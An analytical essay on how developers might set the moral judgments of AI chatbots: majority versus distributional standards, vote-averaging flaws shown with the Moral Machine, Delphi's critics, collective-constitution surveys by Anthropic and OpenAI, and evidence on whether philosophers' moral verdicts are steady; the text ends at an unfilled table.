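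India and China together have about 2.9 billion people, just over a third of the world's population. Suppose that 20% of people there condemn some action and 65% of people in every other country do. Just over 49% of people worldwide would then condemn it, so a model following the global majority would treat it as acceptable, even though most people in every country except those two condemn it. Counting one vote per country instead of one per person would reverse the result. The developer has to decide whether to give equal weight to people or to countries.

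Much smaller differences can matter on a question that is nearly tied. In Britain, which has about 70 million people, the four-point lead for never taking back a cheater is about 2.8 million people, if the poll holds for the whole population. If a developer pooled Britain with the United States, a one-point lead among Americans for the opposite answer, about 3.5 million people, would outweigh it.

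The best argument for following the majority in the user's own country is that conventions are local. Someone who asks whether it was rude to leave a wedding early wants to know how the other guests will take it. Jiang and colleagues found that their model, Delphi, classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. A global majority view on kissing would not help in either country. But the user's country is only a rough guide to which conventions apply. A woman in London who has quarreled with her mother-in-law in Mumbai may have offended her by Indian standards rather than British ones.

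A developer might therefore follow local majorities on conventions and the majority of a wider population on weightier matters. Someone would have to decide which cases are which, and it is hard to say how. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites recent work in moral psychology arguing that no coherent line separates moral norms from conventional ones. For example, arriving two hours late for dinner breaks a convention and may also hurt the person who cooked.

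Nobody offers much of an argument for following the developer's country, but models come close to doing so by default. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, describe models as resembling Western, educated, rich and democratic populations more than others, and object that one deployment then serves every country with one country's values. The evidence on everyday judgments is more mixed, as the good match between GPT-4 and people from "Confucian" countries showed. It is harder to dispute their point that the countries furthest from a model's default generally have the least data, computing power and access to developers to correct it.

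Dao-Sy and colleagues also show why phrases like "the values of Vietnam" or "the values of Germany" can mislead. Answers to the World Values Survey vary within a country by age and social position. The split between older and younger Britons over taking back a cheater is an example. A national figure therefore depends on how many old and young people the country has, and it may describe neither group.

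Their method represents each country with a small panel. They use survey data to describe a young, a middle-aged and an older person from the country, as well as its population overall, and prompt a model to answer as each. They then move the model's answer towards the panel's average. But a plain average can move the answer in a direction that one group rejects. In their example, three members are mildly in favor of something and one is strongly against, yet the average comes out mildly in favor. To avoid this, they search near the average for an answer that no member strongly objects to, and rely less on that search when repeated runs disagree.

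Across 20 countries, this method brought six of the seven models tested 10 to 24% closer to people's measured preferences, and the smallest model 3% closer. A paragraph in the prompt describing the country's values had almost no effect. The main test used crash dilemmas, so the gain may differ in size for family quarrels, although the method also improved results on a test of social norms.

However, the panel members are simulated, and Dao-Sy and colleagues cite earlier work in which such descriptions changed a model's moral decisions more than the same traits change real people's. The survey also covers only about 66 countries and territories, so for much of the world, a developer who wanted to follow the user's country would first have to survey people there.

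### The Moral Machine and the trouble with averaging

The largest attempt to collect votes on how a machine should make moral decisions was about self-driving cars. The proposals that followed show what can go wrong when someone turns votes into a rule for new cases, though crash dilemmas aren't everyday moral judgments.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw a car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should kill. The dilemmas varied details such as the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The project gathered 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Answers differed between countries, for example in how strongly people favored the young over the old.

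The researchers who ran the website presented it as a way to gather public input. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) went further and proposed a way to let the votes decide. It used about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people, or some 14 choices each. The method has three steps:

1. Describe each outcome by a list of numbers, such as how many people die and how old they are.
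2. Estimate from a person's choices how much weight that person gives to each number. Multiplying the weights by the numbers and adding up gives a score for each outcome, and the person should prefer the outcome with the higher score.
3. Average the weights over all voters, and let the car choose whichever outcome scores higher on the average weights.

The idea is attractive because a car will meet situations on which nobody has voted. One objection is that the weights measure what individuals prefer rather than anything of moral value. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes this objection to a similar analysis of the same website. Another problem is that the third step can treat a minority worse than its size would suggest.

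Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied this in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* with a model of two groups. The minority makes up a share α of the population, less than half, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow. If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the groups disagree more often as the angle between the arrows widens, reaching half of all cases at 90 degrees and every case at 180 degrees. Averaging the weights produces a third arrow between the two, closer to the majority's.

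Feffer and colleagues then asked how many of the disputed cases the minority wins. If A is the majority's arrow, D the minority's and C the average, the answer is

$$\frac{\text{angle between } C \text{ and } A}{\text{angle between } D \text{ and } A}$$

For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results when everyone reports their views honestly:

| Share of all cases on which the groups disagree | Share of disputed cases that the minority wins |
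|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

The minority always has less than 30% of the influence on the result, and it has the least when the disagreement is greatest, because arrows that point in nearly opposite directions mostly cancel, leaving a result that points almost entirely in the majority's direction.

People may also exaggerate to move the average. If the minority overstates its view, the majority can overstate its own just enough to put the average exactly where it wants. The minority is too small to do the same. Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the two sides reach a stable point, where neither could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. For a minority of 30%, such a point exists unless the groups disagree on more than about 86% of cases. The members of a group don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the groups'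 sizes and where the average lies.

How much this matters for everyday judgments depends on who votes and why. Crowd workers paid a few cents to label stories about weddings and rent don't know where the average lies and have little reason to care. But if a large developer announced that its chatbot would follow a public poll on, say, smacking children, campaigners on both sides would care a great deal.

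The charge of "tyranny of the majority" applies more strongly to a plain vote on each case than to averaging. In the two-group model, the minority wins no disputed cases under a vote, even when everybody is honest. The same happens with one of the alternatives that Feffer and colleagues consider, which takes the median of each weight instead of the mean. Another alternative, which resembles the distributional standard, picks one person at random and follows that person's views. The minority then wins 30% of disputed cases on average, and nobody gains by lying, but economists have long disliked the method because it leaves too much to chance.

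Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the two uniform groups are a simplification, but maintain that the problem remains when views within a group vary. People often win on one question and lose on another. Someone who is outvoted on the phone question may agree with the majority about loans and weddings, and so have little to complain about overall. The majority standard is much harder to defend to people who lose on almost everything, such as members of a small religious community whose views on marriage, modesty and family duty all differ from those of the people around them. An auditor could look for this by counting how often the model's verdicts go against each group's views.

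### Delphi and the step from description to prescription

Delphi was a direct attempt to teach a model the moral judgments of a crowd. Jiang and colleagues compiled about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations from existing datasets and trained the model on most of them. Delphi classified "killing a bear" as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing one to please a child as wrong. On cases outside its training data, it matched the crowd workers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and, in the 2025 journal version, 79.5% for GPT-4.

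Members of the public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and many of them tried to break it. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the website added a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues also report several failures. For example, Delphi accepted practicing the drums at 12:15 p.m. but called it rude at 12:30, and it found genocide "okay" if it creates jobs. Hardly anyone in the crowd would have agreed with these answers, so they are failures to follow the majority rather than results of following it. Current models would probably avoid most of these failures.

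The critique by Talat and colleagues would apply even if Delphi predicted the crowd's judgments perfectly. A survey can report that most people call something rude, but a model that answers "It's rude" presents the average view to the user as the correct one, without justification. Talat and colleagues note that in parts of Europe a majority holds prejudiced views about Roma people, and a model trained on a crowd's judgments could learn those views and present them as moral verdicts. Majorities also change their minds, partly because dissenters argue with them. Talat and colleagues describe turning existing opinions into verdicts as "populism without democracy", because the model appeals to the majority but gives people no chance to take part or answer back.

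Jiang and colleagues argue that learning from a crowd is better than programming in general moral principles. Humanity hasn't agreed on such principles, so a team that programmed some in would be imposing its own, which they consider "not an appropriate social role for scientists alone". They also deny that Delphi prescribes anything. They want people to read its answers like the results of the World Values Survey, which reports what most people in a country believe without telling anyone to believe it. Claiming that everyone should accept the dominant opinion would take additional arguments, which they say they do not provide.

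The comparison with a survey works only if the model's answers are worded as survey results, such as "Most of the American crowd workers we asked would call this rude." "It's rude" is a judgment, even if the website carries a disclaimer. The defense helps a chatbot's developer even less, because a man who asks whether he was wrong to read his wife's messages wants a judgment, and a chatbot that follows the majority standard gives him one. The two teams are closer on this point than their exchange suggests, since both hold that it takes further argument to get from what a majority thinks to what people should do.

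It is reasonable to worry about scientists imposing their principles, but they still make choices when they use a crowd. Someone chose these workers, who were mostly educated, white and American. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), the first version of the critique, points out that the team also had three workers rate whether each of the model's free-form answers was plausible and went with the majority. Under Condorcet's theorem, three people are too few for majority voting to add much reliability.

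The team didn't rely only on the crowd's judgments. It also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by asking whether 213 kinds of people, such as women or homeless people, had each of 38 rights. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor and homeless people, and additional training on judgments about such groups cut this to 0.7%. The declaration in effect set a minimum standard, and Jiang and colleagues accept that it excludes some views, including support for slavery. Excluding those views seems plainly right, but scientists chose this principle and gave it priority over the crowd's judgments. In the 2025 version, they claim more modestly that learning from many people's judgments reduces the role of the researchers' own values without removing it.

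Schuster and Kilov argue that the crowd's answers can't count as a vote that would give people who disagree a political reason to accept the result, as they accept a lost election. In a referendum on whether a history of drug abuse should affect someone's place on the waiting list for an organ, voters can debate the proposal, know what they are voting for and see how the votes add up. Crowd workers who label hundreds of transplant cases don't debate a proposal or know what rule a model will extract from their answers, and even afterwards nobody can say what difference any one answer made.

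The objection is strongest for systems that allocate organs, select job applicants or set prison sentences. A user can ignore a chatbot's opinion about a wedding, so a developer needs less authority to offer one. Still, a model may give the same judgment to millions of people who have no say in it. A developer could meet part of the objection by openly polling people on the questions users often ask, publishing the results, and having the model mention them. For example, the model could tell the husband that about seven in ten Americans think it is rarely or never acceptable to look through a partner's phone in secret. He would then know whose opinion he was getting and how widely it was shared.

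## Matching the distribution of views in a representative sample

Suppose 53% of people condemn an act and 47% accept it. A model that follows the majority will condemn it every time, so almost half the population will never get an answer they agree with. Under the distributional standard, the model would accept the act in about 47% of conversations. To check whether a model does this, an auditor needs a representative sample of people's views and a measure of how far the distribution of the model's answers is from it.

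### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure assumes just two verdicts, acceptable and unacceptable. For each case, the auditor takes the share of people who call the act acceptable and the share of the model's answers that do, and works out the absolute difference:

$$\Delta = \left| P_{\text{people}} - P_{\text{model}} \right|$$

The difference is 0 when the model's answers split exactly as people's do, and 1 when everyone gives one verdict and the model always gives the other. The overall score is the average across cases. When a question has two possible answers, Santurkar's agreement score is 1 − Δ.

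A model that always condemns the act in the example agrees with the majority, but its difference is 0.47. If it also always condemns an act that 95% of people condemn, its difference there is only 0.05. A model that always gives the majority's verdict can therefore do very well on a test made up mostly of acts that people agree about, so it makes sense to report the measure separately for each consensus level. The measure also doesn't show whether a model is too lenient or too strict.

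### Making the sample resemble the population

Here is an invented population with three groups, and a sample that represents them badly:

| Group | Share of population | Members who accept the act | Share of sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 20% | 3 |
| B | 30% | 80% | 70% | 0.43 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 10% | 1 |

In the whole population, the share who accept the act is

$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.47$$

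In the sample it is

$$0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.67$$

A developer who trusted the sample would think that two thirds of people accept the act, when most people condemn it. A model that matched the sample perfectly would be 0.20 away from the population. The sample would also mislead a developer who follows the majority, because most people in the sample accept the act.

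Reweighting corrects this by giving each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each member of A then counts as three people, and each member of B as a little less than half a person. The weighted share is 0.47 again.

The correction makes the result less precise, because counting a few people three times each also magnifies their quirks. If the sample had 1,000 people, the reweighted result would be about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 490.

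Reweighting also corrects only for recorded traits, and it assumes that the members of A in the sample think like the members of A outside it. Members of A who join online surveys may be more easygoing than the rest, so that 50% of those in the sample accept the act. The reweighted share would then be 59%, still above one half when the true share is below it. And if the sample contains nobody from a group, reweighting can't recover that group's views.

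### What a single asker gets

Suppose a random member of this population asks the model about the act. The table shows how often the asker would agree with the answer under three policies. Group C is evenly split, so half its members would agree whichever verdict the model gives.

| Policy | A | B | C | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority's verdict | 70% | 20% | 50% | 53% |
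| Draw answers in proportion to people's views | 51% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Fit the verdict to the asker's group | 70% | 80% | 50% | 71% |

Under the proportional policy, the asker and the model both accept the act with probability 0.47 × 0.47 and both condemn it with probability 0.53 × 0.53, so they agree with probability of about 0.50.

Proportional answers never agree with more askers than the majority's verdict does. The gap is largest when 75% of people share a view, where the majority's verdict agrees with 75% of askers and proportional answers with 62.5%. The case for the distributional standard is therefore that it treats the groups alike, not that it satisfies the most people. A member of B agrees with the model one time in five under the majority's verdict, while everyone agrees with it about half the time under proportional answers. Fitting the verdict to the asker does best on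 this count, though whether people should get the verdict they already favor is a separate question.

Someone who asks only once doesn't experience this as fairness. The man who read his wife's messages would get a strict or lenient answer by chance, and he couldn't tell that from the reply. His wife might ask the same question that evening and get the opposite answer. If he kept asking, and each answer had a 47% chance of being lenient, he would have an 85% chance of getting at least one lenient answer in three tries. Only the developer or an auditor, who can look at thousands of conversations, would see that the answers were proportional.

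A defender could reply that a friend's advice is also a matter of chance, since people don't choose their friends for their views on phones. The reply has some merit, because if millions of people consult one model, varied answers would keep the advice in a society about as varied as its opinions, while a fixed verdict might gradually push everyone the same way. But a friend believes the advice and can be argued out of it. It is stranger for a model to draw a verdict at random and then write reasons to fit it, and most users would probably object if they knew.

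The model could instead report the split, for instance that a little under half of people would accept the act. This gives a single asker the whole distribution without randomness. But it doesn't tell him whether he was wrong, and it requires a roughly accurate estimate of how people's views divide.

### How far models are from a crowd's split

Russo and colleagues measured this on 1,618 dilemmas from forum posts, which they had rewritten and filtered. The dilemmas had 51,776 human judgments, or about 32 each. The researchers had ten models judge each dilemma as many times as people had, then compared how the models' judgments and the human judgments were split.

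The best single models, all from OpenAI, were off by 0.25 on average, and Anthropic's Claude models by 0.28. Pooling the answers of all the models reduced this to 0.22. The models came close to people's judgments on nearly unanimous cases and did worst on the most divided ones, where the OpenAI models were off by about 0.34 and the pooled answers by about 0.30. In the 2025 preprint, Russo and colleagues report that even the best models often settled on a single verdict in these divided cases, usually "acceptable".

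Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because any model that leans heavily towards one verdict will be further from people when people are split. On an evenly split case, a model that gives the same verdict 84% of the time differs from people by 0.34. So the result shows that models still favour one verdict fairly strongly when people are divided, not that they understand easy cases better than hard ones. This is a problem for matching the distribution of views, because that standard differs most from following the majority in divided cases. The OpenAI models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

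The 2026 conference version keeps all these figures from the preprint but swaps the shares of comments that cleared and condemned the poster, which were 63% and 27% in the preprint. The preprint is probably right, since Yudkin and colleagues found that 31% of the forum's verdicts went against the poster. The shares add up to only 90% in both versions, although the researchers kept only these two verdicts.

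Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons. They used a language model to pick out the values each explanation appealed to, which produced 3,783 different expressions, many as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". Software grouped similar expressions, and five people then tidied the groups into a list of 60 values.

The models' ten most frequent values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most frequent. The two lists share nine values, so the models appeal to much the same values as people do, but far more repetitively. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

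Style may explain some of this contrast. Models tend to write in the vocabulary of an ethics textbook, which software can sort easily, while forum users write things like "family comes first", which software could sort into several groups. But style alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

### Steering a model with other people's values

Russo and colleagues then tried to bring the models' answers closer to the forum's with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. It changes only the prompt, so it needs no retraining. It has four steps:

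1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's explanations across the whole dataset.
2. Adjust these frequencies for each topic, since people may appeal to different values when they discuss money than when they discuss friendship. The method draws each topic's frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of proportions. A setting, which the researchers put at 10, controls how far a topic can depart from the overall frequencies.
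3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles as there were human judgments. A profile is a short list of values with weights that add up to 1.
4. Give the model one profile at a time and ask it to judge the dilemma in light of those values.

One of the forum's users had refused to pay for a brother's graduate school despite being able to afford it. A profile that stresses autonomy might lead the model to accept the refusal, and one that stresses compassion might lead it to condemn it. The profiles contain no verdicts, so the model could in principle keep its old answer and change only the justification.

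The average difference in verdicts fell from 22 percentage points for the pooled models to 8. Russo and colleagues report this as a 64.3% improvement, meaning a reduction in the difference, not a rise in agreement. The ten most frequent values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%.

Two other ways of varying the prompt did not help. Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender gave no better results than the plain OpenAI models did. Profiles built from six broad moral categories used in psychology, such as loyalty and fairness, did no better than the pooled models. A fairly specific description of what a person cares about seems to help a model more than a demographic one.

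The headline figure may overstate the improvement because the value frequencies came from the same comments as the verdicts the models had to match. On 300 new dilemmas, the difference fell from 24 points to 11. This 54.2% improvement is still large, and it is the better guide to what a developer could expect.

The difference for the most divided cases reportedly fell from 31 points to 5, which is surprisingly good. In 32 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from 50% by about 7 points on average. A model with exactly the right odds should therefore usually miss by more than 5 points, unless the profiles spread its answers more evenly than chance would.

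None of this helps a user who sees only one reply, so Russo and colleagues also tested a version that merges several profiles into a single explanation covering a range of reasonable views. They showed 100 people five dilemmas each, with a merged explanation and an ordinary one. Participants preferred the merged explanation 51.6% of the time. They rated it as representing more viewpoints and as about equally clear and useful. The preference is too small to matter much to a developer, but it suggests that users wouldn't mind getting more than one view.

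A bigger limitation is that the forum's users are not a representative sample of any wider population. They are disproportionately young, white and left of center, and the data include only those who chose to comment. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that the data probably reflect Western, Anglo-American norms. Reweighting can't easily fix this, because few commenters state their age or gender. The researchers estimated these traits for the rest from the other forums where they posted, but such estimates are too rough for reliable reweighting. In terms of the invented case, the forum may have far too many members of B, so a developer who matched it more closely could move a model further from the country's views.

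### Views that belong together

A model can match the right population on every question and still misrepresent the people in it. Suppose half of a population is strict about everything and the other half is lenient about everything. A model that tosses a coin for each question will match the 50–50 split on every one. But if a user asks it four questions, about a phone, a diary, a bank statement and a locked drawer, its answers will be all strict or all lenient only one time in eight. Otherwise, the user will get a mixture of verdicts that nobody in the population holds.

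Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, found a problem of this kind in phi-3, a small open model. They tried to make it answer 193 questions from the World Values Survey as each of ten groups would, including Germans, women and conservatives. They either told the model in the prompt which group to answer for, or used a version of it that had received extra training on Reddit posts by members of that group.

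The trained versions matched people's answers to individual questions more closely than the prompted model did. The prompted model was slightly better at reproducing which answers rise and fall together across groups, but neither approach did this well. An auditor who checked only the individual questions would have picked the trained versions and missed this failure. Because the study looked at averages for ten groups, it can't show how badly a model would misrepresent the combination of views one person holds.

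A simple remedy would be to draw one profile at the start of a conversation and keep it throughout. This resembles a method Feffer and colleagues considered, which follows one randomly chosen person. The advice would then be consistent, but the user would still get a strict or lenient adviser by chance.

### Asking the public for principles

Instead of relying on forum comments, developers can recruit people and ask them what a model should do. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this, though they mostly asked about a model's general behavior rather than everyday matters such as weddings and loans. They still had to decide whom to ask and what to do when people disagreed.

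*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own, and they contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't fulfill, such as keeping up with the news, which left 275 statements.

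To choose among these, they used software that sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The lowest score among the included statements was about 0.72, equivalent to roughly 85% agreement in each group. A statement that 95% of one group and 70% of the other agreed with would score 0.67 and be excluded, despite its large overall majority. Unlike a simple majority vote, this protects a smaller group from principles that many of its members reject.

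However, this method finds statements that nearly everyone agrees on and leaves out the rest, so it doesn't match a distribution. For the three groups in the invented case, a statement that the act is acceptable would score 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.12, and the opposite statement would score 0.07, so neither would be selected. For everyday judgments, the method would probably produce principles against cruelty and lying, but nothing about taking back a partner who cheated.

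Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own principles. The first model showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well on language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether it behaved as the public wanted.

They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without the screening had produced poor data. They expected this to introduce little bias, citing a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But the other 42% may well differ from them in age and education. The sample also wasn't balanced by race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it.

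### OpenAI's survey

In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed replies to prompts where the best behavior is debatable. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company's earlier pilot studies, also with around 1,000 people, did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

The newer survey's participants varied widely in age and background, but they had to be able to read English, which excludes most of the world. About a third lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. To represent the world, each US participant would need a weight of about one eighth, and the many countries without participants would still be missing.

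Each participant ranked four replies to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the ranking. OpenAI sensibly had a model write three of the four replies to reflect different opinions about the best answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which presents 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, warns that the candidate replies models normally produce are too similar for people's choices among them to reveal how their values differ.

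To measure agreement with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank replies according to the document and compared its rankings with those people gave the same replies. OpenAI reports agreement of about 80%. The participants did not vote on the document itself. OpenAI notes that the document leaves room for interpretation and that the model had earlier been trained on human preference data, so it might agree with people partly because it had learned what they like. The 80% is therefore better evidence that people agree with the model's judgments than that they agree with the document.

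Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopting some and declining others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, lists examples. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content about any topic or politician for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of mass targeting. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more work on safeguards.

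OpenAI used this survey, too, mainly to find shared preferences. It left disagreement among participants to future research and suggested that it might one day offer several defaults with different outlooks. Several defaults would represent the distribution of views more closely than any single set of rules can.

### Keeping or condensing the disagreement

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same 1,000 or so participants' answers to find out why they preferred some replies over others. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

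Hitzig and colleagues released two versions. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, even when they conflict. For the condensed version, language models and human reviewers merged duplicates and kept up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. The researchers acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

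One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another is to include the Islamic context that explains why people accept the practice. The condensed version omits the Islamic context and calls for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

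In another prompt, a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The condensed criteria require the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree with this requirement, but a parent whose religion teaches otherwise would get the view that prevailed among the participants.

Keeping every criterion doesn't guarantee that minority views will count. Hitzig and colleagues score a reply against the full version by multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If half the raters give a criterion 8 and the other half give it −8, the average is 0 and the criterion has no effect on the score, although the disagreement is still in the data. A criterion with 16 raters also counts twice as much as one with the same average rating but a single rater, and the criteria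 that participants added had only one rater each.

A follow-up study with 982 people, 297 of them new, shows the effect of averaging. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one ranking per prompt, both versions ordered about three quarters of the pairs of replies the same way as the combined ranking. Individual people preferred the reply with the higher score only a little over 60% of the time. The two versions did almost equally well, so condensing the criteria loses little for predicting an average, but it could lose much more for representing people who are far from that average.

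The dataset also has too few participants per prompt to estimate precisely how people divide on each one. With around 17, a measured split of 50–50 could easily be 60–40 or 40–60 in the wider population, even if the participants were a random sample of it.

### Who kept the last word

In all of these projects, company staff decided how to use the opinions that people outside the company supplied. Huang and colleagues wrote the first statements that participants saw and decided which contributions were out of scope. They also set the cut-off at 95 ideas from the public, to match the number in Anthropic's own list of principles. Within those limits, participants' votes determined which statements were included.

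OpenAI kept more discretion, as its reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and practical constraints. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the whole Model Spec, in which public feedback is one of several sources of changes and staff from across the company approve the final text.

OpenAI had a decent reason to overrule survey participants on tailored political content. Participants considered each prompt in isolation, and one persuasive message to one voter looks harmless. The danger comes from sending a different message to each of a million voters, which nobody could see from the survey. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* likewise prohibits campaign messages aimed at individuals or segments of the public. OpenAI's failure to show participants its final proposals is harder to excuse.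 The company concedes that it may therefore have misread their answers.

A company has fewer reasons of this kind to overrule the public on everyday moral questions, since a lenient view of leaving a wedding early doesn't become dangerous when a model repeats it a million times. A company that wanted to match the public on such questions could put the cases to a representative sample, with enough people per case to measure the split. It could publish the results alongside the model's own answers, so that anyone could compare them and ask the company to explain the difference.

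## Deferring to experts or to reflective judgment

Better polling measures people's opinions more accurately, but some of those opinions will still be hasty, ill-informed or self-serving, so a developer might want a model to follow better ones. The model could follow experts in moral judgment (the expert standard) or the conclusions that ordinary people would reach on reflection (the reflective standard). People often treat the two as the same.

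A developer can easily get an expert's verdict by asking. It is much harder to find out what a user would think after a month of careful reflection, because the user will probably never do the reflecting. But the reflective standard doesn't require anyone to defer to somebody else. A husband who has read his wife's messages may not care what a professor thinks of it, but still care what he would think once he had calmed down.

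### Finding an expert without knowing the answers

Schuster and Kilov describe MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. In scenarios such as a patient refusing treatment, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) applied to each possible response, then named the right response. The program worked out a rule that explained all her choices and used it to predict her advice in new cases. It needed one right response per training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Its builders had to choose their expert in advance and couldn't use the program to check that choice.

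In many fields, results show who the experts are. Strong chess players win games, and good weather forecasters are right about the rain. Moral advisers have no comparable record. If a columnist tells a woman to forgive her sister and the two are still close ten years later, the advice worked out well, but that doesn't settle whether she owed her sister forgiveness. Testing candidates on clear-cut cases wouldn't help, because nearly everyone would pass. Relying on credentials means trusting whoever awards them. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) raises the more basic worry that proposals for artificial moral experts assume moral expertise is possible at all.

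Still, we can test for moral expertise in two ways without knowing the right answers. People who judge well should give the same verdict on a case however it is presented, because contradictory verdicts can't both be right. They should also mostly agree with one another, at least if moral questions have right answers. Failing these tests is evidence against expertise, but passing both wouldn't prove it, since a group can be consistent and agree on the wrong answer. Researchers have tried both tests on professional philosophers, who are the most obvious candidates for moral expertise.

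### Whether philosophers' verdicts are steady

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed moral cases to philosophers and two comparison groups in different orders. In one pair of cases, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In "Switch", a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In "Push", the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. Most people reject the push and many accept the switch, but people who see Push first are much less likely to accept the switch. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the comparison groups.

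The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. According to the doctrine of the double effect, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming someone as a side effect, which would explain why pushing the man is worse than flipping the switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch first and 46% if they had seen Push first. When the researchers arranged two pairs of cases to sway opinion one way or the other, the figures were 70% and 28%. Even among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets the results to mean that philosophical skill in such cases lies more in finding principles to justify a verdict than in reaching the verdict from principles.

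The finding about principles did not replicate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) surveyed 497 philosophers and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. This time, 59% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw the opposite order. The new questionnaire differed in several ways, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but the earlier figures of 70% and 28% deserve little weight.

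The finding about verdicts did replicate. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch as equally bad or good when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. Wording had a bigger effect in other scenarios, where participants chose between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. When the text gave the number who would be saved, 32% of philosophers and 43% of other academics chose the gamble. When it described the same options by the number who would die, 79% of philosophers and 83% of other academics did.

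Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to think about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long but were swayed just as much. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems, and those who said they already had a stable opinion, were also swayed just as much. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say this surprised them, and they still suspect that enough expertise would help.

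Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, are slightly more favorable to philosophers. They tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing affected the philosophers somewhat less overall, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by diverting it towards a fisherman. Whether the question mentioned the people saved or the person killed reliably affected laypeople's answers but not philosophers'. Horvath and Wiegmann think this is a real advantage, though one scenario out of five is weak evidence. They add that philosophers can't tell by reflection alone which cases they will judge better than other people.

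This evidence shows that philosophers' judgments aren't noticeably steadier than other people's, which removes one reason for deferring to them. It doesn't show that they judge worse. Philosophers might do better on cases about weddings and loans than on cases about boxcars and sharks because they have practice with ordinary quarrels, but other people have that practice too.

### Whether philosophers agree

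For *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) surveyed 1,785 philosophers in 2020, about 23% of those invited. The table shows how many accepted or leaned towards the main answers to five questions. It omits other answers, and on some questions people could choose more than one answer.

| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
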